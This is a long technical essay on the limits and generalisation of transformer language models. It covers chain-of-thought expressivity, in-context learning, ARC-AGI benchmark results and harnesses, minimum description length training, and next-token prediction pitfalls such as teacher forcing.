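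Fixed weights don't cause this limit. A recurrent network, an older design that processes one token at a time and updates a running summary, also has fixed weights after training. In later experiments, Merrill, Sabharwal and Petty found that a single-layer recurrent network learned to track rearrangements. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not, and neither did S4 and Mamba, two state-space models that also seem to process tokens in order but are designed to run in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism also makes training on huge datasets affordable.

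Models can fail at a cup game for reasons other than this limit. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) proved that following five or more identical objects through a video is as hard as the swap problem. But the leading video models it tested scored near chance with three cups and five swaps, and did no better with two cups. Accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap, even though tracking one swap requires little depth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote coherent lists of swaps that did not match the video. When Liu and Lee trained Molmo2 to write out each object's path before answering, its accuracy passed 90%. Since the three-cup game has a fixed-depth shortcut, the gain is better evidence of improved perception than of computation beyond TC⁰.

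### Writing the steps down

A language model does not have to answer in one pass. With a chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps and then reads them back. Every token it writes takes another pass through the same weights, and that pass can use everything written so far. For the cups, the model can write the whole arrangement after each swap:

start: 1 2 3 4 5
swap places 1 and 3: 3 2 1 4 5
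swap places 3 and 5: 3 2 5 4 1
swap places 2 and 4: 3 4 5 2 1

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so the work per step stays the same however long the list is. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers are enough. Li and colleagues proved a much more general result, that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The transformer writes the value of one gate at a time and looks up that gate's inputs among the values already written.

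Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this power grows. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer solves with about t written steps, and TIME(t) the set that a Turing machine solves in about t steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right-hand side,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half means that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, moving one cell at a time. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up the moves to get the cell's location, then looks back for the last step that wrote there. The right half means that a transformer that writes t tokens cannot do more than a Turing machine could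 in roughly t² + n² steps.

| Number of written steps for an input of n tokens | Example with n = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Only problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | All problems a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cup swaps, and some others |
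| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. Their constructions use idealised attention and a slightly altered transformer. They also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

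Even so, the result considerably weakens the objection that the weights are frozen. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's program from its tape and runs it. A transformer that imitates a universal machine could run any program in its prompt without changing its weights, provided it can write enough steps.

The small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* behaved much as the theory predicts. Those trained to write the arrangement after every step were perfectly accurate up to 128 rearrangements, the longest length tested. When the written steps were replaced with filler, accuracy fell to chance. But models that wrote the arrangement less often, and so had to combine several rearrangements at a time, also stayed at chance. A four-layer model can combine about 30 in one pass without writing anything, so combining two or three should be expressible, and the failure seems to come from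 training.

He and colleagues also gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The largest was right 62% of the time on four rearrangements with its full chain of thought, but no model exceeded 3% when filler replaced the chain of thought. The researchers take this to confirm their theory, but four rearrangements is a very short list, and the models did equally badly with filler on addition modulo 60, which a single pass can express. A model trained to reason in writing may just do badly when filler replaces its reasoning, which could also explain part of the 52 to 82 percentage point drop that the same replacement caused on mathematics tests.

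### Frozen weights that learn

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words each followed by its French translation, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to Chollet, the prompt selects one of the small programs the model stored during training. If so, the model is retrieving a program and learning nothing new.

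Frozen weights can also hold a procedure for fitting a function that the model has not stored. Linear regression shows how. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the model must predict the y that belongs to a new input x. Start with a weight vector w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on the loss ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². The result is

w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for the new input is therefore

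w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

The last formula compares the new input with each example, multiplies the result by that example's output, and adds up the products, without using a gradient. An attention layer does exactly this if we leave out its softmax, so a forward pass can give the same prediction as one training step on the examples.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.1, one step gives a slope of 1, which predicts 3 for x = 3. Further layers can carry out more steps, which raise the slope to 1.5 and then 1.75, and the prediction to 4.5 and then 5.25, closer to the correct answer of 6. The slope of 2 comes from the prompt and is not stored in the network's weights.

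Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) worked out this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They also trained small transformers without softmax on many regression problems and found that the trained networks behaved very much like it. These results establish less about language models than the title suggests. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected that the set-up is too far from models trained on ordinary text. One difference they found is that reordering the examples changes a language model's answers but not the sum above.

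Chollet's explanation and von Oswald's are more similar than they seem. A routine that works out a slope from examples is memorised in training, but the model can use it to learn any straight line, though not a rule of a different kind. The range of new rules that a model's stored routines can handle is what matters in practice, and Chollet designed a test to measure it.

### ARC-AGI as a test of novelty

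An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by colouring in every enclosed area. The solver is then given a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid exactly. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should help little. Chollet predicted that a language model would be unable to solve any problem without a direct equivalent in its training data, however simple, and that adding layers and data would not help.

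One response was to let the weights change for each puzzle. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues made practice problems out of each puzzle's own examples. They hid one output grid at a time, added rotated and reflected copies, and briefly trained a small set of extra weights on these problems. After the model answered, they discarded those weights and trained new ones for the next puzzle. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public puzzles this way. Chollet's objection to static models does not apply to this system, but the system still adapts by ordinary gradient descent on a few examples.

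The models that later did best kept their weights fixed during the test and reasoned at length instead. Chollet and colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and their paper that May reported that the released version of o3 scored 3.0% on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. Alberto's newsletter commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90%.

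Searching over explicit programs also works on these puzzles, though less well so far. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network that looks for the shortest program to explain each puzzle. Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combining it with a neural solver scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. This gives some support to Chollet's proposal to combine the two approaches, especially where computing power is scarce.

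ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares a model with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

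A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. A very low score can therefore include levels that the model finished slowly, and a score of 30% does not mean that it solved 30% of the games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
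| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first figure was the best at the launch. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the last in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from ARC Prize's own harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back its moves. Scores from custom harnesses can be misleading. With a harness that researchers had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

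General-purpose settings also make a large difference to scores. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the official test held GPT-5.6 Sol back because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's own run kept the reasoning and summarised older material when space ran out. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score from that run as 38.3%, compared with 7.8% on the official test. That is nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark.

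ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. The Standard score is the one to compare with other models. Neither harness retrains the model, so what it can do with the same weights depends heavily on how much of its earlier work it can read back. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation it invented, and that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

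These results are hard to reconcile with Chollet's prediction of helplessness. The games came with no instructions, ARC Prize does not publish the games used for scoring, and the weights stayed frozen. But it is unclear how new the games were to the models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though nobody outside the company knows whether it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

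These models write long chains of reasoning, and their developers also train them on rewards, so the scores don't show what a single pass can do or what next-word prediction alone can teach. Chollet could classify the models with o3, as systems that search for a solution while working on the problem. The scores would then not refute his argument about frozen curves, but the argument would no longer apply to most leading language models, even though they are still transformers trained by gradient descent.

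## When the lowest loss is not the general solution

Chollet's third premise is that training rewards any shortcut that fits the targets. The proof that cross-entropy is lowest at the data's own distribution doesn't rule this out, even for inputs that can occur in the data, because it concerns the expected loss, which averages over everything the source could produce. Training minimises the loss on a finite sample, where a wrong model can have a lower loss than the correct one.

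### Eight strings

Suppose a source writes n a's and then the same number of b's, giving strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. After each a, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to write another, so n = 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. In one sample of eight strings, n = 1 occurs five times, n = 2 twice and n = 3 once. This sample is ordinary, since about a third of all samples of eight contain nothing longer than aaabbb.

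The true rule has a total loss on these strings of

5 ln 2 + 2 ln 4 + ln 8 = 8.32 nats

A table that copies the sample's frequencies gives the three lengths probabilities 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Its total loss is

5 ln(8/5) + 2 ln 4 + ln 8 = 7.20 nats

The table has the lowest possible loss on this sample because it matches the sample's frequencies. But it gives n = 4 a probability of zero, and an eighth of the source's strings have n = 4 or more. The loss is infinite on any string that a model gives zero probability, so the table's expected loss on new strings is infinite.

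A less drastic error is to keep the coin but estimate its bias. The sample contains 8 decisions to stop and 4 to continue, so the best-fitting coin stops two-thirds of the time.

| Model | Total loss on the sample (nats) | Expected loss per new string (nats) | Probability of n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule (stop with probability 1/2) | 8.32 | 1.39 | 0.063 |
| Fitted coin (stop with probability 2/3) | 7.64 | 1.50 | 0.025 |
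| Table of frequencies | 7.20 | Infinite | 0 |

Ranking the solutions by their loss on the sample gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by their loss on new strings. The fitted coin is only slightly wrong, because it still allows every n. The table has no rule for n above 3, just as an image denoiser with the lowest possible training loss can only copy its training pictures.

### A correct network that loses

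In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) looked for the same reversal in a real network, a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps. Their source was like the one above, except that it continued with probability 0.7 and could also produce an empty string.

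First they set the weights of a small LSTM by hand. One number in its memory goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. During the b's, the network predicts another b while the number is positive and the end of the string when it reaches zero. Weights of 127 hold the gates fully open or shut so the count doesn't drift. The network was right for every n up to 1,500, and the researchers say it is provably right for any n.

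They then trained 3,360 LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent. The runs varied the number of training strings from 500 to 10,000, the random seed and the starting weights. They also varied four common defences against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the sample:

- L1 adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, multiplied by a chosen strength.
- L2 does the same with the squares of the weights.
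- Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training.
- Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out strings stops improving.

The trained network with the lowest loss on held-out strings was trained only on n up to 21. Its memory contained an imprecise counter. The network handled every n up to 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

| Network | Training loss per symbol | Accuracy, n = 1 to 1,500 |
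|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.358 | 100% |
| Best trained | 0.358 | 77.3% |
| Best trained without early stopping | 0.357 | 65.0% |

The network in the last row has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions at the steps where only one symbol is possible. A network that always predicted b would score 99.87%, since it would miss only the end of each string. This network scored 65%, so it also made many errors elsewhere, yet its training loss was 0.001 lower than that of a perfect network.

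L1 and L2 penalties made the ranking worse. With the weakest penalty tested, the loss near the hand-built network was 250 under L1 and 37,200 under L2, compared with 16.7 and 42.3 near the best trained network. Those penalties were far larger than the cross-entropy, but a weaker one would not have reversed the order, because the two networks had almost the same cross-entropy and the hand-built network's weights of 127 gave it a larger penalty.

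Lan and colleagues also computed the loss of networks close to the hand-built one by changing its weights along two random directions. Under L2, the neighbour with the lowest loss scored 99.87%, the same score as always predicting b. Under the strongest L1 penalty, the neighbour with the lowest loss scored 0%.

The best of the 3,360 runs used early stopping but no L1, L2 or dropout. Early stopping helps by ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, which suggests that the minimum is not at the general solution.

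One hand-built network cannot show that every correct LSTM has a loss above the minimum. The researchers acknowledge that another LSTM might count equally well with smaller weights. They cite a proof by El-Naggar and colleagues (2023) that, in a simpler recurrent network with a single ReLU layer, the weights that produce correct counting do not minimize cross-entropy or squared error.

### Counting the bits in the weights

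Lan and colleagues propose changing what training minimises. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as compression. Imagine sending the training data to someone as a message in two parts. The first part describes the model, and the second describes the data using the model's probabilities. The best model is the one with the shortest total:

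total length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

The second part is the cross-entropy again, in bits and summed over the whole sample. The first part discourages memorising, because a stored detail lowers the total only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the model. Because both parts are in bits, they can be added without choosing a penalty strength, which L1 and L2 require.

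The length of the first part depends on how the sender writes down a weight. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote each weight as a fraction, using a code for whole numbers that marks where each number ends. The code has a 1 for each binary digit of the number, then a 0, then the digits. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so its code is 11010, and 5 is 101, so its code is 1110101. With one more bit for the sign, the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits. The code length depends on how many binary digits the numerator and denominator have, so a smaller weight can take more bits. The weight 1/10 takes 13 bits, but 99/1000, which is slightly smaller, takes 37.

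In the example with eight strings, the true rule needs one number, 1/2, which takes 9 bits. The fitted coin needs 2/3, which takes 11 bits. The table needs 1/4 and 1/8, which take 11 and 13 bits. The remaining 5/8 follows because the probabilities add up to one.

| Model | Bits for the numbers | Bits for the eight strings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 9 | 12.0 | 21.0 |
| Fitted coin | 11 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
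| Table of frequencies | 24 | 10.4 | 34.4 |

The true rule now ranks first. All three models also need instructions around the numbers, such as "write as many b's as a's", which this simplified count leaves out.

More data can change the result. If a sample of 24 strings had the same proportions, the fitted coin would need the fewest bits, 44.1 against 45.0. With 168 strings in these proportions, the table would need the fewest. The chance that the fair coin would produce 168 strings with none longer than n = 3 is less than one in five billion, so it would then be reasonable to accept the table.

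For the LSTMs, the MDL score was 3,920 near the hand-built network and 5,880 near the best trained one. The hand-built network also had the lowest score among the neighbours the researchers checked. This second result is weak evidence, because moving short fractions in a random direction nearly always makes them longer, so a wrong network with short fractions for weights could pass the same check. The first comparison is more informative, although the researchers built their network with the MDL encoding in mind. For example, they used 127 instead of 128 because 127 has one fewer binary digit.

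They also argue that L1 and L2 are poor substitutes for MDL because a tiny weight with many decimal places can hide a great deal of information. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that this depends on unlimited precision. If every weight must be a multiple of some fixed step, a single weight can hold only a few bits, and most of the information lies in which weights are not zero. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proves that as K grows, the smallest penalty of any network that computes the function, measured in units of the step, approaches

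K / log₂ K

Keeping weights small is then nearly the same as keeping the program short, which fits the observation that weight decay sometimes favours a rule over a table. But the theorem applies to transformers that can repeat their layer indefinitely with growing memory. It also describes only the best possible network, which training may not find.

### Evolving networks

The 2021 work had already used MDL as a training objective. Lan, Geyer and colleagues searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to a population of networks and discards those with worse scores. A change could add or remove a neuron or a connection, or alter a weight. Each run used a population of 125,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

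The search used 500 training strings to produce a network for the a's and b's with a single hidden neuron that counts. The network is small enough for a person to follow by hand, and the researchers proved that its probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for every n. A hundred strings were enough for perfect accuracy on that task. The search also found a network that adds binary numbers of any length, using all the pairs of numbers up to 20 as training data.

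None of the ordinary recurrent networks trained for comparison was perfect on any task. The best scored 99.8% on the a's and b's, but a network whose only mistake was missing the end of every string would have scored the same.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared objectives more systematically on six tasks. Besides the a's and b's, these were strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, balanced brackets of one kind, balanced brackets of two kinds, nested sums of 1's, and a toy English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each task they included a correct network in the genetic search's starting population, so with a good objective the search only had to keep that network or find one at least as good. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the lowest possible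 value.

| Task | MDL | L1 | L2 | Cross-entropy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The negative value is possible because the test set is finite. On every task, the search with cross-entropy alone found a network that had a training loss 1.6% to 6.1% lower than the correct network's but did worse on the test. This is stronger evidence than the 0.001 difference between the LSTMs. When the search could change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on all six tasks. The gaps for the other objectives nearly disappeared on the first two tasks, but on toy English they were still almost 40% for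 L2 and plain cross-entropy.

Abudy and colleagues conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but in two of their experiments an imperfect network scored better than the correct one supplied at the start. On the task with two kinds of bracket, the correct network took 579 bits and the data another 2,122, for a total of 2,701. The search replaced it with a 327-bit network that described the data in 2,130 bits, for a total of 2,457, although its test loss was 2% too high. On toy English, the winning network gave zero probability to a symbol that could occur. In both cases, the sample was too small for the correct network's better fit to offset its extra length, though a shorter correct network might still have won.

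In a third experiment, the researchers started gradient descent from the correct weights on three of the tasks, and it moved away from them with L1, L2 and plain cross-entropy. The damage was slight with plain cross-entropy, and on the a's and b's the gap rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The network could still have failed to count with a gap that small, because the test weighted each string by its probability, so strings with n in the hundreds contributed almost nothing.

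The bits needed for the weights rose from 274 to 5,524 in the same run. Since performance barely changed, most of the new bits probably encoded unrounded decimals rather than memorised strings. The same effect may explain much of the trained LSTM's poor MDL score.

### The price of MDL

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, but the number of bits needed to encode a weight as a fraction changes abruptly. Moving a weight from 1/2 to 0.501 lengthens its encoding from 9 bits to 41, and the values in between provide no usable slope. Abudy and colleagues therefore used genetic search, running each search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while their gradient descent runs finished on a personal computer in under an hour. The networks had at most a few dozen neurons, compared with billions of weights in a language model.

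Even at that size the search can fail. In 2021 the search never found a correct network for two kinds of bracket, although the researchers had built one by hand that had a better MDL score than anything the search produced. They suspect that small improvements don't lead to a memory for nested brackets because such a memory is useless until all its parts are in place.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses a smooth version of MDL that replaces each exact weight with a probability distribution. Weights that need little precision then take few bits, and gradient descent can be applied to the total. The test task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A transformer that started from hand-set weights needed about 870 bits for its weights and was right on all the longer test strings. Transformers that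 started from random weights and used the same objective fitted the training data perfectly, but needed 2.8 million bits and got 60.4% of the longer strings right, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. The general solution scored much better on the objective, but gradient descent did not find it from random weights.

The principle can also be used to measure complexity without encoding the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the two-part message depends on how precisely the sender rounds the weights. In their alternative, the sender encodes the training labels in blocks, using a network trained only on the earlier blocks. The receiver already has the inputs and trains an identical network on the labels received so far, so the weights never have to be sent. They measure the model's complexity as the number of extra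 bits this takes compared with encoding all the labels with the final network. In their experiments on two collections of small photographs, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. They used it to assess networks after ordinary training, not as an objective.

### Would more data close the gap?

A thousand strings is a tiny sample compared with the trillions of tokens that language models train on. As a sample grows, its frequencies approach those of the source, so the model with the lowest training loss approaches the true distribution.

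This objection is correct for common inputs. Fitting one number to N strings makes the average loss on those strings about 1/(2N) nats lower than the true value would, which is a standard result in statistics. With a million strings, the difference is half a millionth of a nat, and the fitted coin is almost exactly fair.

Long strings are rare in the source that Lan and colleagues used, where the probability that a string has n ≥ k is 0.7^k. The length of the longest string in a sample therefore grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

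| Training strings | Typical longest n |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 |
| 1 million | 39 |
| 1 billion | 58 |
| 1 trillion | 77 |

Doubling the longest n in the training set requires squaring the number of strings. The best trained LSTM began to fail at n = 73, and only about one string in 200 billion has an n that large or larger. If a network lost an extra 10 nats on every such string, its expected loss would rise by about 0.00000000005 nats per string. Even with a billion training strings, fitting a single number to chance variation in the sample lowers the training loss by ten times that amount.

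More data therefore fixes only part of the problem. It removes the advantage of fitting chance patterns in the sample, so the wrong network's loss is no longer meaningfully lower than the correct one's. But the two losses are then practically the same, and the inductive bias of training determines which network it finds. Errors on very rare inputs still hardly affect the loss, and errors on inputs longer than any in the training set don't affect it at all. Engineers can add longer examples so that the loss measures errors at those lengths, but it still won't measure errors on inputs that are longer still.

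A short description does not guarantee success on long inputs either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the usual argument for MDL, which starts from the fact that at most 2^k rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Suppose a rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the source's inputs. The probability that it nevertheless fits N random examples is at most e^(−εN), so the probability that any bad rule of k bits or fewer fits them all is at most

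2^k × e^(−εN)

With 10,000 examples and ε at 1%, this is below 3% for rules of up to 139 bits, the length of the network that counted a's and b's in the 2025 experiments. So if a rule that short fits every example, it is very likely to be right on at least 99% of new inputs from the same source. But the remaining 1% could include every string with n above 12. The evolved networks handle long strings because a counter, which works for any n, takes fewer bits in that code than a list of lengths.

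## What next-word prediction teaches, and what training on rewards changes

Language models train on text that people wrote, so sentences that hardly anyone would write barely affect their loss. One such sentence is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A program that decodes secret messages handles it as easily as an ordinary sentence, but GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, decoded the last word as "own" instead of "owl".

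### The pull of likely text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this kind of mistake from the training objective. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.) They expected language models to be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

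The first factor on the right measures how well an output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common that output is as text. If only one output fits the input, the first factor is zero for every other output, so the second has no effect. But a trained network rarely gives a wrong answer a probability of exactly zero.

The message about the owl was in rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. It turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". Suppose that, from the letters "bjy" alone, a model favours "owl" over "own" by 19 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence, combining the two factors gives odds of about 53 to 1 in favour of "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's mistakes should follow this pattern, not that it calculates the factors separately.

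To test the prediction, they took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They swapped in improbable words of the same length to make a less likely set, then shuffled the words of that set to make a very unlikely one. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy when the correct answer came from the ordinary set and when it came from the shuffled set.

| Task | Ordinary sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
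| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

A more targeted test changed one word in each sentence, as with the owl. GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 both produced the likely word more often than the correct one.

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention about 150 times less often online. With numbers, where both orders are common, it scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself. On rot-10, a rare cipher, it sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the message, including "To be or not to be".

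A general procedure for shifting letters that sometimes makes mistakes would also do worse on unlikely sentences, because likely words would replace the misread ones. But it should work about equally well for every shift, so the much worse results on rare shifts are better evidence that GPT-4 had learned rot-13 as a special case.

These scores are out of date, and most of the prompts asked for an answer without intermediate steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to write a chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared, except on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i".

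*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that o3-mini, a later reasoning model, decoded 98.4% of test words across all 25 possible shifts at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o scored 79.5% with the same kind of prompt. Rare shifts are therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a good reasoning model. But all the test words were highly probable, so the result doesn't show whether unlikely answers are still harder.

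### How teacher forcing hides the plan

During training, a language model predicts each word from the true preceding words, even where its own predictions would have been wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It follows from the cross-entropy loss and lets a transformer train on every position at once.

When the model later writes by itself, each new word depends on the words it has already written, including any mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, about 37% of its 100-step answers will be right. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a different problem, in which the model never learns the crucial step during training.

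Their path-star task uses a map with several arms of equal length that meet at a centre. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Here is a small example:

connections: 3→8, 5→9, 2→4, 5→7, 9→2, 7→3
centre: 5, goal: 8
answer: 5, 7, 3, 8

A person can solve this by working backwards, because only 3 leads to 8, only 7 leads to 3, and only 5 leads to 7. But with teacher forcing, a much simpler method gets most of the answer right. When the model predicts the 3, the correct 7 is already in its input, so it only has to find the connection that starts at 7. It can find the 8 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner.

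The cheat fails at the first step, because more than one connection leaves the centre. With five arms of four steps each, a model that uses the cheat has to guess the first step but gets the other three right, so in training it predicts 80% of the steps correctly, with an average loss of 0.40 nats per step. When it writes a path by itself, it reaches the goal only 20% of the time.

The loss favours a correct solution, which would have a loss of zero, but gradient descent has trouble reaching it because the cheat removes the easier steps towards it. Without the cheat, a model could first learn that the path ends at the goal, then find the place before the goal, then the one before that. Once the model can predict those places by cheating, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. It then has to learn the whole backward search from its errors on the first step, where finding only part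 of the path doesn't reduce the loss. More data doesn't help, because the cheat works on every example.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) summarises the original experiments. Two versions of the GPT-2 language model, one already trained on ordinary text, and a Mamba state-space model did no better than chance, even with two arms of five places each.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy was to hide the earlier parts of the answer during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* reports that this worked inconsistently. Later methods still show the model the real text but also make it predict further ahead. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that predicting several words at once reduces the cheating. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple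 Future Tokens* (2025) describes a version that did better on the task than other multi-word methods. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) takes a simpler approach, inserting a future subgoal into the training text.

Looking ahead may require the network to keep a belief state, a summary of the text so far that is enough to predict everything that follows. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that neither next-word nor multi-word training guarantees that a network will form one. For example, a text might start with A or B, continue with ten x's and end by repeating the first letter. A transformer can predict the x's without keeping track of the first letter, then look back at it to predict the last letter. It can get every letter after the first right, even though its internal state during the x's isn't a belief state.

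*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a loss for predicting the network's own next internal state. Its model solved nearly 100% of problems on every path-star graph tested. In the same paper, several rival methods for training models to predict further ahead made ordinary next-word prediction noticeably worse.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the path-star task, which *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* calls an extreme case. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites evidence that a single internal state of an ordinary language model can be used to predict several upcoming words, so training on natural text evidently teaches some looking ahead. A model that can write a chain of thought can also solve the path-star task easily by writing the path backwards, which takes one lookup per step,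 and then reversing it.

### Why a lower loss can mean fewer solved problems

If a program can check answers, a model doesn't have to be right the first time. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the best one. Suppose every problem has exactly one correct answer, and Model A gives that answer a probability of 1/8 on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 0.99 on nine problems out of ten, but 1/1,000 on the tenth.

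| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the correct answers (nats) | 2.08 | 0.70 |
| Problems solved with 1 attempt | 12.5% | 89.1% |
| Problems solved with 64 attempts | 99.98% | 90.6% |

B has a much lower cross-entropy and does far better with one attempt, but A does better with 64 attempts. Cross-entropy is an average over all the problems, so a model that predicts most of them very well can have a low cross-entropy even if it almost never finds the answer to a few.

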